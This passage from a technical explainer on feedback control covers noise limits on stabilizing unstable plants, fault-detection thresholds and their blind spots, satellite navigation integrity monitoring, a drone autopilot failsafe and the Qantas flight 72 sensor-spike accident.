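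For the running plant, let the controller transmit −g x(k) and let the link add noise n(k) of variance s², so that x(k+1) = (1.2 − g) x(k) + n(k). The transmitted power is then g²s²/(1 − (1.2 − g)²), the same as the variance of x under white sensor noise at a controller gain of g. As before, it is smallest at a gain of about 0.37, where it is 0.44s². If the link cannot carry a signal of that power, no value of g can stabilize the plant within the link's power limit.

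The general condition for discrete time, when the controller can measure every state variable, is

signal-to-noise ratio > (product of the squares of all unstable eigenvalues) − 1.

A plant's eigenvalues are the factors that multiply its natural patterns of motion at each step without control. An eigenvalue is unstable if its magnitude is greater than 1. The plant in the running example has a single eigenvalue of 1.2, so it needs a ratio of 1.2² − 1 = 0.44. A plant with two such eigenvalues needs a ratio of 1.07, and one whose offset doubles at every step needs a ratio of 3.

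The limit has a counterpart in information theory. A link with a signal-to-noise ratio R can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + R) bits per step. For R = 0.44, this is log₂ 1.2, or 0.26 bits. Johannesson, Rantzer and Bernhardsson (2012), in *Optimal Linear Control over Channels with Signal-to-Noise Ratio Constraints*, quote the data-rate theorem, which requires exactly this rate, the sum of log₂ of the unstable eigenvalues, over an error-free digital link. Because the running plant multiplies any uncertainty about x by 1.2 at every step, the measurements must supply enough information to shrink it by at least as much. That is about one bit every four steps, the time an offset takes to double.

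Johannesson and colleagues add that the basic condition remains necessary even for nonlinear and time-varying controllers, so a trained neural network must meet it too. They also cite a bound showing that, when disturbances act on the plant, the variance of x grows without limit as the ratio approaches its minimum, so a usable loop needs a ratio well above 0.44.

Some plants first respond the wrong way. An aircraft told to climb may sink briefly, because the tail pushes down to raise the nose. Braslavsky and colleagues show that if a linear controller with fixed settings sees only the output of an unstable plant of this kind, it needs a strictly higher signal-to-noise ratio. The increase depends on the plant's zero, a growth factor z such that an input growing by z at every step can produce no output at all. For one unstable eigenvalue λ and one such zero, the minimum becomes

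(λ² − 1) × ((zλ − 1)/(z − λ))².

With λ = 1.2, a zero at 2 raises the requirement from 0.44 to 1.35, and a zero at 1.5 raises it to 3.1. As the zero approaches 1.2, the requirement grows without limit because the plant's unstable motion hardly appears in its output. Each additional step of delay multiplies the example plant's minimum by 1.44, so one extra step raises it from 0.44 to 0.63.

A controller whose settings vary periodically in time can lower the requirement of a continuous-time plant almost to the basic value. Braslavsky and colleagues warn that this makes the loop less robust, especially where it lowers the requirement most. Another time-varying scheme in their paper drives x to zero despite the noisy link, but then an arbitrarily small disturbance at the plant's input makes the transmitted power grow without bound.

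### Stability margins and Doyle's counterexample

All these tolerances depend on the plant model being right. Stability margins measure how wrong the model can be before the loop becomes unstable. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the loop's gain can be multiplied while the loop remains stable, and the phase margin is the extra phase shift, usually from delay, that it can tolerate. In the running example, multiplying the gain by m changes the closed-loop coefficient from 0.5 to 1.2 − 0.7m, which stays between −1 and 1 for m between 0.29 and 3.14. The loop also remains stable with one extra step of delay, but not with two.

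A loop tolerates less noise as it nears instability. If the controller gain drops to 30 per cent of its design value, the running example is still just stable, but the worst-case gain from noise to x rises from 1.4 to 21. Noise of size 0.24 can then drive the plant past the point of no return, compared with 3.57 at the design gain.

Military flight control specifications typically require a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin of 6 decibels, a factor of two. The X-29 was so unstable that a deviation could double in about 0.12 seconds. Stein showed from the airframe and computer hardware alone that it could not meet the specification. His idealised design had a phase margin of only 35 degrees. Several design teams had failed to find an acceptable design, and the aircraft flew under a special exemption.

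A controller can also have a tiny margin when the hardware would allow a better one. In the 1970s engineers knew that a controller which minimises an average quadratic cost, and which measures every state variable exactly, has a guaranteed phase margin of 60 degrees. Many hoped for something similar when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements with a Kalman filter, a combination known as LQG control. In 1978 John Doyle published a counterexample with two state variables:

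dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

The disturbance w is white noise of intensity σ, the measurement noise v is white noise of intensity 1, and the controller minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal controller multiplies both state estimates by f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal filter corrects both estimates with the gain d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Now let the actuator deliver m times the command, while the filter still assumes m = 1. Doyle showed that the loop can be stable only if

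1 + (1 − m) d f > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1) d f > 0.

The first condition requires m to stay below 1 + 1/(d f). If q and σ are both 60, then d and f are both 10, and an actuator that is 1 per cent too strong destabilises the loop. If q and σ are both 9,600, an excess of 0.01 per cent is enough. No choice of q and σ allows more than 6.25 per cent. The second condition sets a lower limit on m, which also approaches 1 as d and f grow. The noise in this example is exactly what the designer assumed. The loop fails because the filter predicts the effect of each command from a slightly wrong model, and the two large gains multiply the mismatch.

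Control engineers of the time often regarded large q and σ as a way to make a design less sensitive. Doyle concluded that LQG control guarantees no margin, so designers must test the margins of every design. He also suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter, which trades some optimality for robustness.

The problem also affects learned controllers. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) computes a discrete-time version of the counterexample in which the optimal controller tolerates gain factors only between 0.9802 and 1.0007, with a phase margin of 0.07 degrees. A learning algorithm whose reward is based on the same cost, in a simulator with the same noise, is trained towards this controller, so its result becomes more fragile as it learns better.

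Fragile plants also take more data to learn. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) derived a lower bound on the extra cost of any linear controller learned from a fixed set of recorded runs. In their version of Doyle's plant, a single number σ sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on large commands. The extra cost is proportional to 1/σ^1.5 divided by the number of runs, so making σ a hundred times smaller requires a thousand times as much data. Less sensor noise makes learning harder because the optimal controller becomes more aggressive and more sensitive to the model. Lee and colleagues found similar behaviour in a plant that is stable on its own. They concede that the Doyle-type example is contrived, but similar sensitivity occurs in real plants that respond strongly to some combinations of inputs and weakly to others. Fictitious noise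 helps here as well, but the resulting controller remains suboptimal however much data is collected.

*How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021) studies this question using simulated camera images of a pole balanced on a cart. Lee and colleagues varied the point on the pole that the camera tracks and the amount of camera noise, and compared reinforcement learning with a robust controller based on a learned model. They report that reinforcement learning on this task needed a large number of samples to find an effective controller in the set-ups that robust control theory predicts to be fragile.

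## Turning a noise bound into a failure alarm

A noise tolerance holds only while the noise stays within an assumed limit, N. If no sensor error exceeds N and the plant model is right, the difference between the measurements and the model's predictions has a maximum. A larger difference can trigger an alarm, because it shows that the noise, the model or a component no longer fits the assumptions.

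### The largest healthy residual

A residual is the difference between a measurement and what a model predicted it would be. In the running example, the previous reading and the previous command are enough to make a prediction:

r(k) = y(k) − 1.2 y(k−1) − u(k−1),

where u is the command after the actuator limit. Substituting the plant equation cancels both x and u, which leaves

r(k) = n(k) − 1.2 n(k−1).

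The residual of a healthy loop therefore contains only noise. It is largest, at 2.2N, when two successive errors have size N and opposite signs. This limit doesn't depend on the controller, so it would be the same if a neural network chose the commands.

*Fault Detection for Grid-Forming Inverters in Islanded Droop-Controlled AC Microgrids* (Intriago, Intriago and colleagues, 2022) uses the general form of this limit to detect faults in the electronics that set the voltage and frequency of an isolated power grid. The threshold is the supremum of the fault-free residual, the smallest value that this residual cannot exceed under any permitted disturbance. The alarm sounds only when the measured residual exceeds the threshold, so there are no false alarms as long as the assumptions hold.

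The alarm can still miss faults. If the sensor error jumps by J, the residual also jumps by J, but ordinary noise can cancel up to 2.2N of it. A jump above 4.4N therefore always triggers the alarm, while a jump between 2.2N and 4.4N triggers it only if the noise does not cancel too much of the jump.

The supremum is harder to compute with several sensors and state variables. In *Dynamic threshold computation in fault detection for discrete-time linear systems*, Liu, Wang and colleagues recompute it at every step, so the threshold starts wide while the plant's initial state is uncertain and tightens as the estimate settles. On a model of a vertical take-off aircraft, they compared a method that limits only the overall size of the residuals with one that sets limits for each residual. When the noise in each channel had its own limit, the largest fault the first method missed was 0.14 of a unit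 fault, a size the second method just detected.

Feedback can make faults harder to see. Esna Ashari and Feron (2018) point out in *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* that it weakens a fault's effect on the plant. In the running example, a steady push of 0.3 would make the uncontrolled plant diverge, but moves the controlled plant only to 0.6. The residual rises by 0.3 in both cases because the prediction already includes the controller's response. On a laboratory helicopter under feedback control, all three of Esna Ashari and Feron's detectors responded to a sideways force and to added weights.

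### Blind spots

A constant sensor bias is much harder to detect than a jump. If the sensor reads too high by b, this adds b to the new reading and 1.2b to the prediction, so the residual changes by only −0.2b. Without other noise, a bias of 11N raises no alarm, yet it shifts the plant by 1.4 × 11N = 15.4N. A sudden bias of that size would trigger the alarm, but one that builds up to 11N over four steps can avoid it.

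A stuck sensor is worse. Let N be 0.1, so that the threshold is 0.22, and suppose the sensor sticks at zero. The residual at that moment is half the last reading, which is at most 0.12 because healthy readings stay within 0.24. After that, the controller commands zero, the model predicts a reading of zero, and the sensor reports zero, so the residual is zero and the alarm never sounds. If the plant was at 0.1 when the sensor stuck, it passes 5, the point of no return, 22 steps later.

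A dead actuator also lets the plant run away, but it does trigger the alarm. The model still includes the commands, but the plant no longer responds to them, so the mismatch exceeds the threshold by the time x reaches about 0.53.

A slower prediction reduces the blind spot for bias. Instead of starting from the latest reading, the model can run continuously and correct its prediction p by a multiple L of each residual:

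p(k+1) = 1.2 p(k) + u(k) + L r(k), with r(k) = y(k) − p(k).

Setting L to 1.2 gives the original residual. With a smaller L, the model keeps more of its own history, and a lasting bias leaves a larger mark:

| L | Threshold | Jump that always triggers the alarm | Largest hidden bias, no other noise | Resulting shift of the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.2N | above 4.4N | 11N | 15.4N |
| 0.7 | 2.4N | above 4.8N | 6N | 8.4N |
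| 0.4 | 3.0N | above 6.0N | 3N | 4.2N |

The slower predictions need more steps to reveal a bias and are a little worse at catching jumps. None of them detects a sensor stuck at zero, because a plant at rest produces the same readings and commands. The only remaining clue is that the readings have stopped fluctuating. The worst-case alarm cannot use this clue, because a hard noise limit allows perfect readings indefinitely. Under a probability model, however, a long run of identical readings is suspicious.

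The reliable remedy is a second sensor. If it has the same noise limit, two healthy readings never differ by more than 2N, so a bias above 4N in one of them can always be detected. A sensor stuck at zero can be detected by the time x reaches 3N, or 0.3 in the example, well before the point of no return. But comparing the two readings doesn't show which sensor is wrong, and it misses faults that affect both equally. A second sensor therefore helps most if it works on a different principle or sits in a different place.

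### Random noise and false alarms

Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so the healthy residual is too, and the engineer has to accept some false alarms and choose how many.

For random noise, the usual residual is the innovation from a Kalman filter, which predicts each measurement and calculates how far off the prediction is likely to be. If the model is right, innovations average zero, have a known variance and are independent from one step to the next. An engineer can therefore raise an alarm when an innovation is more than, say, three standard deviations from zero.

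For several measurements at once, the test uses a single number,

D² = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν,

where ν is the list of innovations and S is the matrix of their variances and correlations. If the innovations are uncorrelated, D² is the sum of their squares, each divided by its variance. In a healthy system, D² follows the chi-squared distribution, which fixes the threshold for any chosen false-alarm probability. A set of course notes on navigation, *Block 8 — Fault Detection, Integrity, and HMI*, gives thresholds for a false-alarm probability of 1 per cent: 6.63 for one measurement and 13.28 for four.

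In one exercise in the notes, the error in a satellite's distance measurement grows by 3 metres every second, and the innovation has a standard deviation of 5 metres. With a threshold of 8.83, which corresponds to a false-alarm probability of 0.3 per cent, the growing error alone triggers the alarm after 4.95 seconds. Lowering the threshold to 4 cuts this to 3.33 seconds but raises the false-alarm probability to 4.6 per cent. In practice detection takes longer, because the filter absorbs part of the error into its position estimate. The filter's calculated uncertainty does not grow as this happens, so navigation systems compute a separate error bound, called the protection level.

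The more disturbance the designer allows for, the more of a sensor bias the filter absorbs, and the harder the fault is to detect. In the running example, with sensor noise of standard deviation s and no disturbances, a lasting bias of 3s eventually shifts the innovation by three of its standard deviations. If the designer allows for a random disturbance as large as the sensor noise, the filter gives new readings more weight, and the same bias shifts the innovation by only 0.6 of its standard deviations.

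Frequent testing turns small false-alarm probabilities into regular false alarms. At ten tests a second, a three-sigma test on a healthy system gives a false alarm about every 37 seconds, which no operator would tolerate for long. Reducing this to one a year requires a threshold of about 5.9 standard deviations. A fault that shifts the innovation by three standard deviations would then take about a minute on average to trigger the alarm, instead of 0.2 seconds. The calculation also assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution out to nearly six standard deviations, where there is rarely enough data to check.

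### Persistence rules and cumulative sums

A persistence rule raises the alarm only after several consecutive readings exceed the threshold. If the innovations are independent and the threshold is three sigma, requiring two consecutive readings increases the average time between false alarms from 37 seconds to 3.8 hours, and requiring three increases it to 59 days. Requiring three also increases the average time to detect a fault that shifts the innovation by three standard deviations, from 0.2 to 1.4 seconds.

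These figures are too good if the residuals are correlated, because values above the threshold then tend to come in groups. A persistence rule can also miss a fault that changes the residual only briefly. In the running example's original residual, a sensor jump of J appears once at full size and afterwards only as −0.2J. Without other noise, a rule that requires three readings above 2.2N misses every jump up to 11N.

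A persistent fault that is too small to push residuals over the threshold regularly still shifts their average. Gustafsson, Åslund and colleagues (2008) show in *On Threshold Optimization in Fault Tolerant Systems* that, when the noise is independent and normally distributed, the best test for a constant shift in a fixed batch of residuals compares their average with a threshold. Averaging 25 residuals cuts the noise's standard deviation to a fifth and leaves the shift unchanged.

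In operation, nobody knows when a fault will start, so a fixed batch may contain mostly healthy readings. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids this problem. With z(k) as the innovation divided by its standard deviation, the simplest version is

c(k) = max(0, c(k−1) + z(k) − 0.5),

with an alarm when c exceeds a limit h. In a healthy system, the subtraction of 0.5 keeps pulling the sum back to zero. After an upward shift of one standard deviation, the sum grows by an average of 0.5 per step. A second sum with the opposite sign detects downward shifts.

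With h = 5, the pair of sums gives a false alarm about every 470 tests and detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10. The three-sigma test gives false alarms slightly more often and needs 44 tests to detect the same shift. The advantage grows as the engineer demands fewer false alarms. At h = 15 and ten tests a second, the sums give a false alarm about every 12 days and detect the shift in 3 seconds. A test on single readings with the same false-alarm rate would take nearly four hours to detect it.

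A cumulative sum also accumulates small errors in the model. If such an error shifts the healthy innovation by 0.6 standard deviations, the sum drifts upwards until it raises an alarm, although nothing has failed.

### Model error and adaptive thresholds

Suppose the running plant's growth factor could be anywhere between 1.1 and 1.3, while the model uses 1.2. The residual then contains up to 0.1x of model error in addition to the noise. This error is negligible near x = 0, but if an operator moves the target so that the plant sits at 2, it contributes up to 0.2. With N = 0.1, the healthy residual can then reach 0.42 instead of 0.22. A fixed threshold has to be at least 0.42, so the alarm is about half as sensitive even when the plant is near 0.

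An adaptive threshold rises only when the model error can be large. Since x differs from the reading by at most N, a safe choice here is

2.2N + 0.1 (|y(k−1)| + N),

which is 0.23 for a reading of zero and 0.43 for a reading of 2. Its drawback is that a faulty reading can raise its own threshold. If the model happens to be exact, the largest bias that escapes detection without other noise grows from 1.1 with the original threshold to 1.44.

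Emami-Naeini, Akhter and Rock (1988), in *Effect of model uncertainty on failure detection*, turned this reasoning into a general design method. Their threshold selector is an inequality whose solution gives the set of sensor failures that an alarm can detect despite model error, the best threshold, and the smallest detectable failure. The best threshold depends on the limit on model error, the noise, the speed of the filter, and the kinds of target changes and failures the designer expects. They had introduced the idea in *Robust Detection, Isolation, and Accommodation for Sensor Failures* (1985), and they applied it to an aircraft turbine engine in both papers.

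*Advanced Detection, Isolation, and Accommodation of Sensor Failures* (Merrill, DeLaat and Bruton, 1987) describes a NASA alarm for the five output sensors of the F100, a fighter jet engine, in a real-time simulation. The alarm runs six Kalman filters in parallel. One uses all five sensors, and each of the others leaves out a different one. If a sensor fails, only the filter that leaves it out continues to match the measurements it uses, so the alarm can detect the failure and identify the faulty sensor. The control system then replaces the lost reading with an estimate.

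Merrill and colleagues first set the threshold from the chi-squared distribution, then raised it to allow for model error. Most of that error occurred while the engine was changing power, so a fixed threshold high enough to cover it was too high for steady running. They therefore used the control system's power-change signal to raise the threshold temporarily, to as much as 5.5 times its steady value. They could then cut the steady value to 40 per cent of its previous level.

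The simulated alarm detected fan speed errors of 200 to 350 revolutions per minute, depending on flight conditions. A simpler check that tested each sensor's residual separately had a threshold of 600. In one test of slow drift at sea level, an earlier version of the alarm reacted only after the fan speed error had reached 1,333 revolutions per minute and thrust had fallen by 44.5 per cent. The improved version reacted at 263, with a thrust change of 1 per cent. The comparison is not exact because the two versions ran on different simulations, but the improved version detected the drift at a smaller error in all but one case.

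The alarm was still somewhat sensitive to model error. A 10 per cent error in the fuel flow measurement caused no false alarms, but Merrill and colleagues estimated that it could raise the smallest detectable compressor speed error by about 50 per cent. *Turbofan engine demonstration of sensor failure detection* reports that NASA later tried the alarm on a real engine at subsonic and supersonic conditions.

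More recently, in *An alternative paradigm of fault diagnosis in dynamic systems*, Ding, Li and Liu (2022) measured how far the recorded commands and measurements lie from the set of all signals the healthy plant could produce. Their threshold depends on the residual itself, and they report that this makes considerably more faults detectable than the established methods do.

### From alarm errors to failure rates

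Commercial flight control electronics typically have to keep catastrophic failures below about one per billion flight hours. Manufacturers do this mainly by duplicating hardware. A model-based alarm could replace some of the duplicates, but certification then has to account for false alarms and missed detections as well as broken parts.

Hu and Seiler, in *A Probabilistic Method for Certification of Analytically Redundant Systems*, do this for a control surface with two actuators. An alarm monitors the first actuator and switches permanently to the second if it detects a fault. If each actuator fails with probability q in an hour, the probability of losing control of the surface in that hour is approximately

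q² + F q(1−q) + (1−D) q(1−q).

F is the probability of at least one false alarm during the hour, and D is the probability of detecting a real failure in time. The first term covers the failure of both actuators, which no alarm can prevent. The second term covers a false alarm followed by a failure of the backup, and the third covers a failure of the first actuator that the alarm misses.

In their example, q is one in a thousand and the alarm tests the residual 100 times a second. A false alarm at any of the 360,000 tests in an hour causes a switch, but the alarm must detect a real failure within 20 tests. This raises the best threshold. For a fault 3.5 times the standard deviation of the noise, the best threshold is about 5 standard deviations. At that threshold, the hourly false-alarm probability is still 0.16, and the alarm catches only 73 per cent of failures in time. The system's probability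 of failure is 4.1 in 10,000 per hour, compared with 10 in 10,000 for a single actuator with no alarm.

Larger faults are much easier to handle. For a fault ten times the noise, the best threshold is 8.4 standard deviations, and the failure probability drops to about one in a million, compared with three in a million for a three-actuator system that fails when any two actuators fail. But for faults no larger than twice the noise, the second actuator barely improves reliability even at the best threshold, and a badly chosen threshold can make the pair less reliable than one actuator.

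Hu and Seiler assume a perfect actuator model, independent noise and actuators that do not fail from a common cause, so their figures are optimistic. Even with a perfect alarm, the failure probability of a system with two such actuators cannot fall below q², or one in a million. To reach one in a billion, each actuator would have to average about 32,000 hours between failures instead of 1,000.

The best threshold also depends on the backup. For a single decision based on an average of M residuals, Gustafsson and colleagues derive

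threshold = A/2 + (σ²/(M A)) ln(p₂/p₁),

where A is the shift that the fault causes, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p₁ and p₂ are the small failure probabilities of the main system and the backup. If both are equally reliable, the threshold lies halfway between the healthy average and the faulty one. With A and σ equal to 1 and five residuals, a backup ten times less reliable raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.96, because a false alarm now costs more.

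Even a correct alarm can make a system less reliable. Gustafsson and colleagues describe a system that fails only if sensors 1 and 2 both fail. When the alarm detects a fault in sensor 1, the system switches to sensor 3 and then depends on it alone. If sensor 3 is less reliable than sensor 2, every correct alarm raises the chance of failure, and the designer should leave the alarm out.

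## Failure alarms in satellite navigation, drones and an airliner

A residual can stay below its threshold even when there is an error, and a pilot descending through cloud on satellite guidance needs to know how large that error could be. Aviation receivers therefore calculate an upper limit on the error during the flight and warn the pilot when that limit becomes too large for the manoeuvre.

### Comparing satellite ranges

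A receiver calculates its distance to each satellite from the travel time of a radio signal. It must solve for four unknowns, three for its position and one for its clock error, so it needs at least four satellites. With more than four, it can check whether all the distances are consistent with one position. This check is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM.

The textbook chapter *Advanced RAIM* introduces the check with two measurements of one position, 0 and 10, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The best estimate is their average, 5. If neither measurement is faulty, their difference divided by √2 also has a standard deviation of 1. Here the difference divided by √2 is about 7, so at least one measurement is almost certainly faulty, but as with any pair of sensors, the check cannot show which.

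With extra satellites in view, the receiver calculates one position from all of them and others that each leave out one or more satellites that might be faulty. A fault shifts the full solution but not the one that leaves out the faulty satellite. If the gap between the two exceeds a threshold, the receiver raises an alarm or looks for a smaller set of satellites that agree. Another common method adds up the squared residuals, as in the chi-squared test.

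### The protection level

The protection level bounds the position error that could be present without an alarm, at a stated probability. Suppose a receiver has three independent measurements of its height, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre and a one in 100,000 chance of being faulty. The average of all three has a standard deviation of 0.58 metres, the average of any two has a standard deviation of 0.71 metres, and the difference between these averages has a standard deviation of 0.41 metres. To keep the total false-alarm probability below four in a million, the threshold for each of the three differences has to be 4.8 standard deviations, or about 2 metres.

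If one measurement is faulty and there is no alarm, the full average is within 2 metres of the average of the two good measurements. The full average can then be wrong by more than, say, 5 metres only if the average of the good measurements is itself wrong by more than 3. The same reasoning applies to every possible fault, and the protection level PL is the value that solves

2Q(PL/σ₀) + Σ pₖ Q((PL − Tₖ)/σₖ) = permitted risk.

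Q(z) is the probability that a normally distributed variable lies more than z standard deviations above its mean, and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the full solution. For each fault k, pₖ is its probability, Tₖ is the threshold and σₖ is the standard deviation of the solution that leaves out the faulty measurements. The example permits a risk of one in 10 million and ignores double faults, which gives a protection level of 3.9 metres.

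This equation depends only on which satellites are available, where they are, and what the designer assumes about noise and faults, not on the actual readings. If the receiver in the example loses one of its three measurements, the protection level rises to 5.9 metres, even if the other two are perfect. The receiver compares this figure with the alert limit, the largest error that the manoeuvre can safely tolerate. If the alert limit is 5 metres, the receiver warns the pilot at once, although nothing is faulty, because it can no longer reliably detect a dangerous fault.

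LPV-200 is a satellite-guided landing approach with a decision height as low as 200 feet. Its alert limits are 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally. The probability that the error exceeds a limit without a warning within six seconds must be below 2 in 10 million per approach. A separate requirement limits the probability of losing service from any cause, including false alarms, to at most 8 in a million per 15 seconds.

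A vertical error of 30 metres would be within the alert limit but still unwelcome near the ground. The WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup (2019), which maintains a reference version of the method, therefore adds a stricter test that the more likely faults must not be able to cause a vertical error above 15 metres, excluding ordinary noise, without an alarm.

### Loose bounds and shared faults

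Large satellite errors occur more often than a normal distribution predicts, so engineers replace the real distribution with an overbound, which *An Efficient Detector for Faulty GNSS Measurements Detection With Non-Gaussian Noises* (2025) describes as the worst possible error distribution without a hardware fault. The usual choice is the narrowest normal distribution that has at least as much probability in each tail as the real errors do. A few large errors can make this distribution very wide. In the example with three measurements, doubling the assumed standard deviation doubles the protection level to 7.8 metres, however accurate the measurements are at that moment.

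Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Availability Integrity Monitoring for Multi-Constellation GNSS Navigation with Non-Gaussian Errors*, estimated how much this reduces availability. They simulated receivers at 288 locations around the world over a day, with satellite clock and orbit errors based on three years of data. With GPS alone and normal overbounds, the service met the 35-metre vertical limit about 86 per cent of the time. Adding the European Galileo satellites made the service worse, although it should have helped. The service was then unavailable 45.7 per cent of the time, and peak protection levels exceeded 60 metres at most locations, because Galileo's errors had heavy tails that made their normal overbounds very loose.

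With overbounds that followed the real errors more closely, the two systems together gave normal service more than 92 per cent of the time. The improvement came from the tighter overbounds and not from the new detection method they required, which did no better than the standard one when Yan and colleagues gave it normal overbounds. Even with the tighter overbounds, less than 4 per cent of the Earth had service 99.5 per cent of the time.

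In the GPS-only simulations with normal overbounds, no vertical error exceeded its protection level, so the loose bounds reduced service availability but not safety. An overbound that is too narrow is more dangerous because it makes the protection level too small, and the receiver may then give no warning when it should.

The fault probabilities can be wrong too. *Advanced RAIM* says that past service alone cannot establish that a fault is as rare as the calculation requires, so the method also relies on commitments from the satellite operators. Faults that affect many satellites of one system at once are the hardest to detect, because the wrong distances can all fit the same wrong position. The chapter reports two such faults in the Russian GLONASS system. In one, the operators adjusted the satellites' clock reference one satellite at a time, which left some on the old reference and some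 on the new. A receiver that also uses a second system can detect such a fault by leaving out the first system entirely. The method neglects faults that affect both systems at once because it considers them sufficiently unlikely.

### A drone's estimator failsafe

ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones and other vehicles, uses a simpler alarm without a protection level. It estimates position and attitude with an extended Kalman filter (EKF), a version of the Kalman filter for nonlinear systems. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* explains how the autopilot checks this filter to prevent "flyaways", in which a drone with a bad position estimate flies off on its own.

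The filter compares compass, position and velocity readings with its own predictions and turns each mismatch into a number from 0 (very trustworthy) to 1 (very untrustworthy). For example, if the satellite position jumps but the accelerometers register no sudden acceleration, the number for position rises. The failsafe triggers when any two of the three numbers stay above a threshold for one second. The autopilot then flashes a light, sounds a tone, sends a message to the ground station and records the event.

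The drone's response depends on its flight mode. In a mode that needs satellite positioning, it switches to landing by default and descends at a set speed, while the pilot can still steer by tilting it. If the pilot is flying manually in a mode that does not need satellite positioning, the drone keeps flying, but the pilot cannot switch to an automatic mode until the fault clears.

ArduPilot shows a flight log in which interference, probably from a nearby radio tower, made the satellite receiver report wrong positions and velocities. The drone began to land soon after both numbers rose above the threshold of 0.8.

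Raising the threshold to between 0.8 and 1.0 makes the failsafe less likely to trigger, but the drone travels further before it lands in a real flyaway. The failsafe responds sooner if the threshold is lowered to 0.6, but aggressive flying can then force an unnecessary landing. ArduPilot describes this trade-off without giving a false-alarm probability, so an operator has to find a suitable value by experience.

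Because the failsafe requires two high numbers, a brief error in only one quantity does not trigger a landing. However, the numbers are not independent, because the satellite receiver supplies both position and velocity. A single faulty receiver can therefore trigger the failsafe, as it did in the logged flight. A bad compass can trigger it only after disturbing the position or velocity estimate.

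A separate part of the filter handles short satellite errors. It predicts each new position and velocity from the inertial sensors and ignores satellite readings that differ too much from the prediction. If the disagreement lasts, usually for about seven seconds, the filter resets its estimates to the satellite values. The reset makes sense if satellite errors are brief, because inertial predictions become less accurate the longer they go uncorrected. But if interference outlasts that period, the filter adopts the false position. The mismatch then shrinks, and the values the failsafe checks can return to normal while the drone is in the wrong place.

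The failsafe will often trigger before the reset because it waits only one second. The failsafe may not trigger if the satellite position is wrong but the velocity is plausible, because then only one of the three numbers is high. Operators can make the filter tolerate larger satellite errors before it resets, but errors from the inertial sensors and compass can then grow larger before the satellite position corrects them.

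### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board when it suddenly pitched nose-down. The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt, 12 of them seriously. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report on the accident, traces it to wrong data from one of three redundant sensor units.

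The data gave the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the A330's flight control computers push the nose down when they detect a high value. Each of the three units supplied its own measurement, and the computers compared them 25 times a second. If one measurement differed too much from the median for more than a second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

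For most measurements, the computers used the median of the three values, which a single wrong value cannot move far. For the angle of attack, they used the average of sensor 1, on the left side of the fuselage, and sensor 2, on the right. Sensor 3 was close to sensor 2, so in a sideways slip both could give similar wrong values, and the median would then be wrong too. To keep errors out of the average, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds whenever sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median.

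When the 1.2 seconds were over, the computers accepted the next average without comparing it with the median or applying their usual limit on how fast the value could change. A single spike did no harm, because it had passed by then. But if a second spike was present exactly when the hold ended, the computers accepted it as valid. The rule for rejecting a faulty unit did not prevent this, because each spike lasted less than a second.

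Airbus reproduced the accident in simulations with two such spikes from unit 1. The true angle was about 2.3 degrees and the second spike was 50.6 degrees, so the computers used their average, about 26 degrees. Two protective functions responded, one adding 4 degrees of nose-down elevator and the other 6. The spike lasted about 0.4 seconds beyond the end of the hold, but the limit on the rate of change then made the false value fall slowly. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's attempts to raise the nose had no effect. The aircraft lost 690 feet before the crew returned it to its altitude, and less than three minutes later it pitched down again, less severely.

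Alarms had begun two minutes before the first pitch-down. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received stall warnings, overspeed warnings and a stream of caution messages, most of them spurious. The crew could not silence the repeated sounds and described them as a significant distraction. A message reported a fault in the inertial part of unit 1, which measures the aircraft's orientation and motion, but none reported a fault in the air data part, which was sending the false angles. Nothing indicated a problem with the flight controls until after the aircraft pitched down.

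The unit marked the spikes as valid and sent them to the other systems. Its processor had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, so a spike could be a correct value for a different quantity. The unit checked whether its values were within a plausible range, but the mix-up happened after that check, and most of the spikes would have passed it anyway.

The computers' design depended on an assumption about how errors are spread over time. Airbus knew that spikes occurred but had seen very few on any one flight. The supplier's failure analysis did not mention repeated spikes. The safety assessment found only one way for false angle data to push the nose down, which was for two units to give wrong values at the same time, and put its probability below one in a billion per flight hour. That figure may well be right, but the accident happened with only one faulty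 unit.

A test flight also contributed to the weakness. The original design, taken from the smaller A320, did not hold old values. During the flight, in 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong together, and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was right. Airbus added the 1.2-second hold in the redesign that followed, and later tests did not include spikes with the timing needed to expose the weakness.

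Years of normal operation did not reveal the problem either. In 2006 the same unit on the same aircraft produced spurious stall warnings for 30 minutes, with no reported effect on the flight path. The ATSB found no other pitch-down of this kind in more than 28 million flight hours. That rate is within the range that certification guidance allowed for an event this severe, although a single accident gives only a rough estimate.

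The investigators could not establish what triggered the fault in the unit. They could neither confirm nor rule out that a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip. Similar concerns returned in October 2025, when a JetBlue A320 pitched unexpectedly and 22 people were hurt, according to FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding*. Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025) reports that Airbus ordered an immediate software change on many aircraft, saying intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls.

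After the Qantas accident, Airbus first told crews to switch off both parts of a sensor unit if its inertial part reported a fault. It then changed the software. According to ATSB (2011), the new version still averages sensors 1 and 2 but no longer holds an old value for 1.2 seconds. It also monitors each sensor for inconsistent or oscillating values and, if it finds a problem, ignores that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

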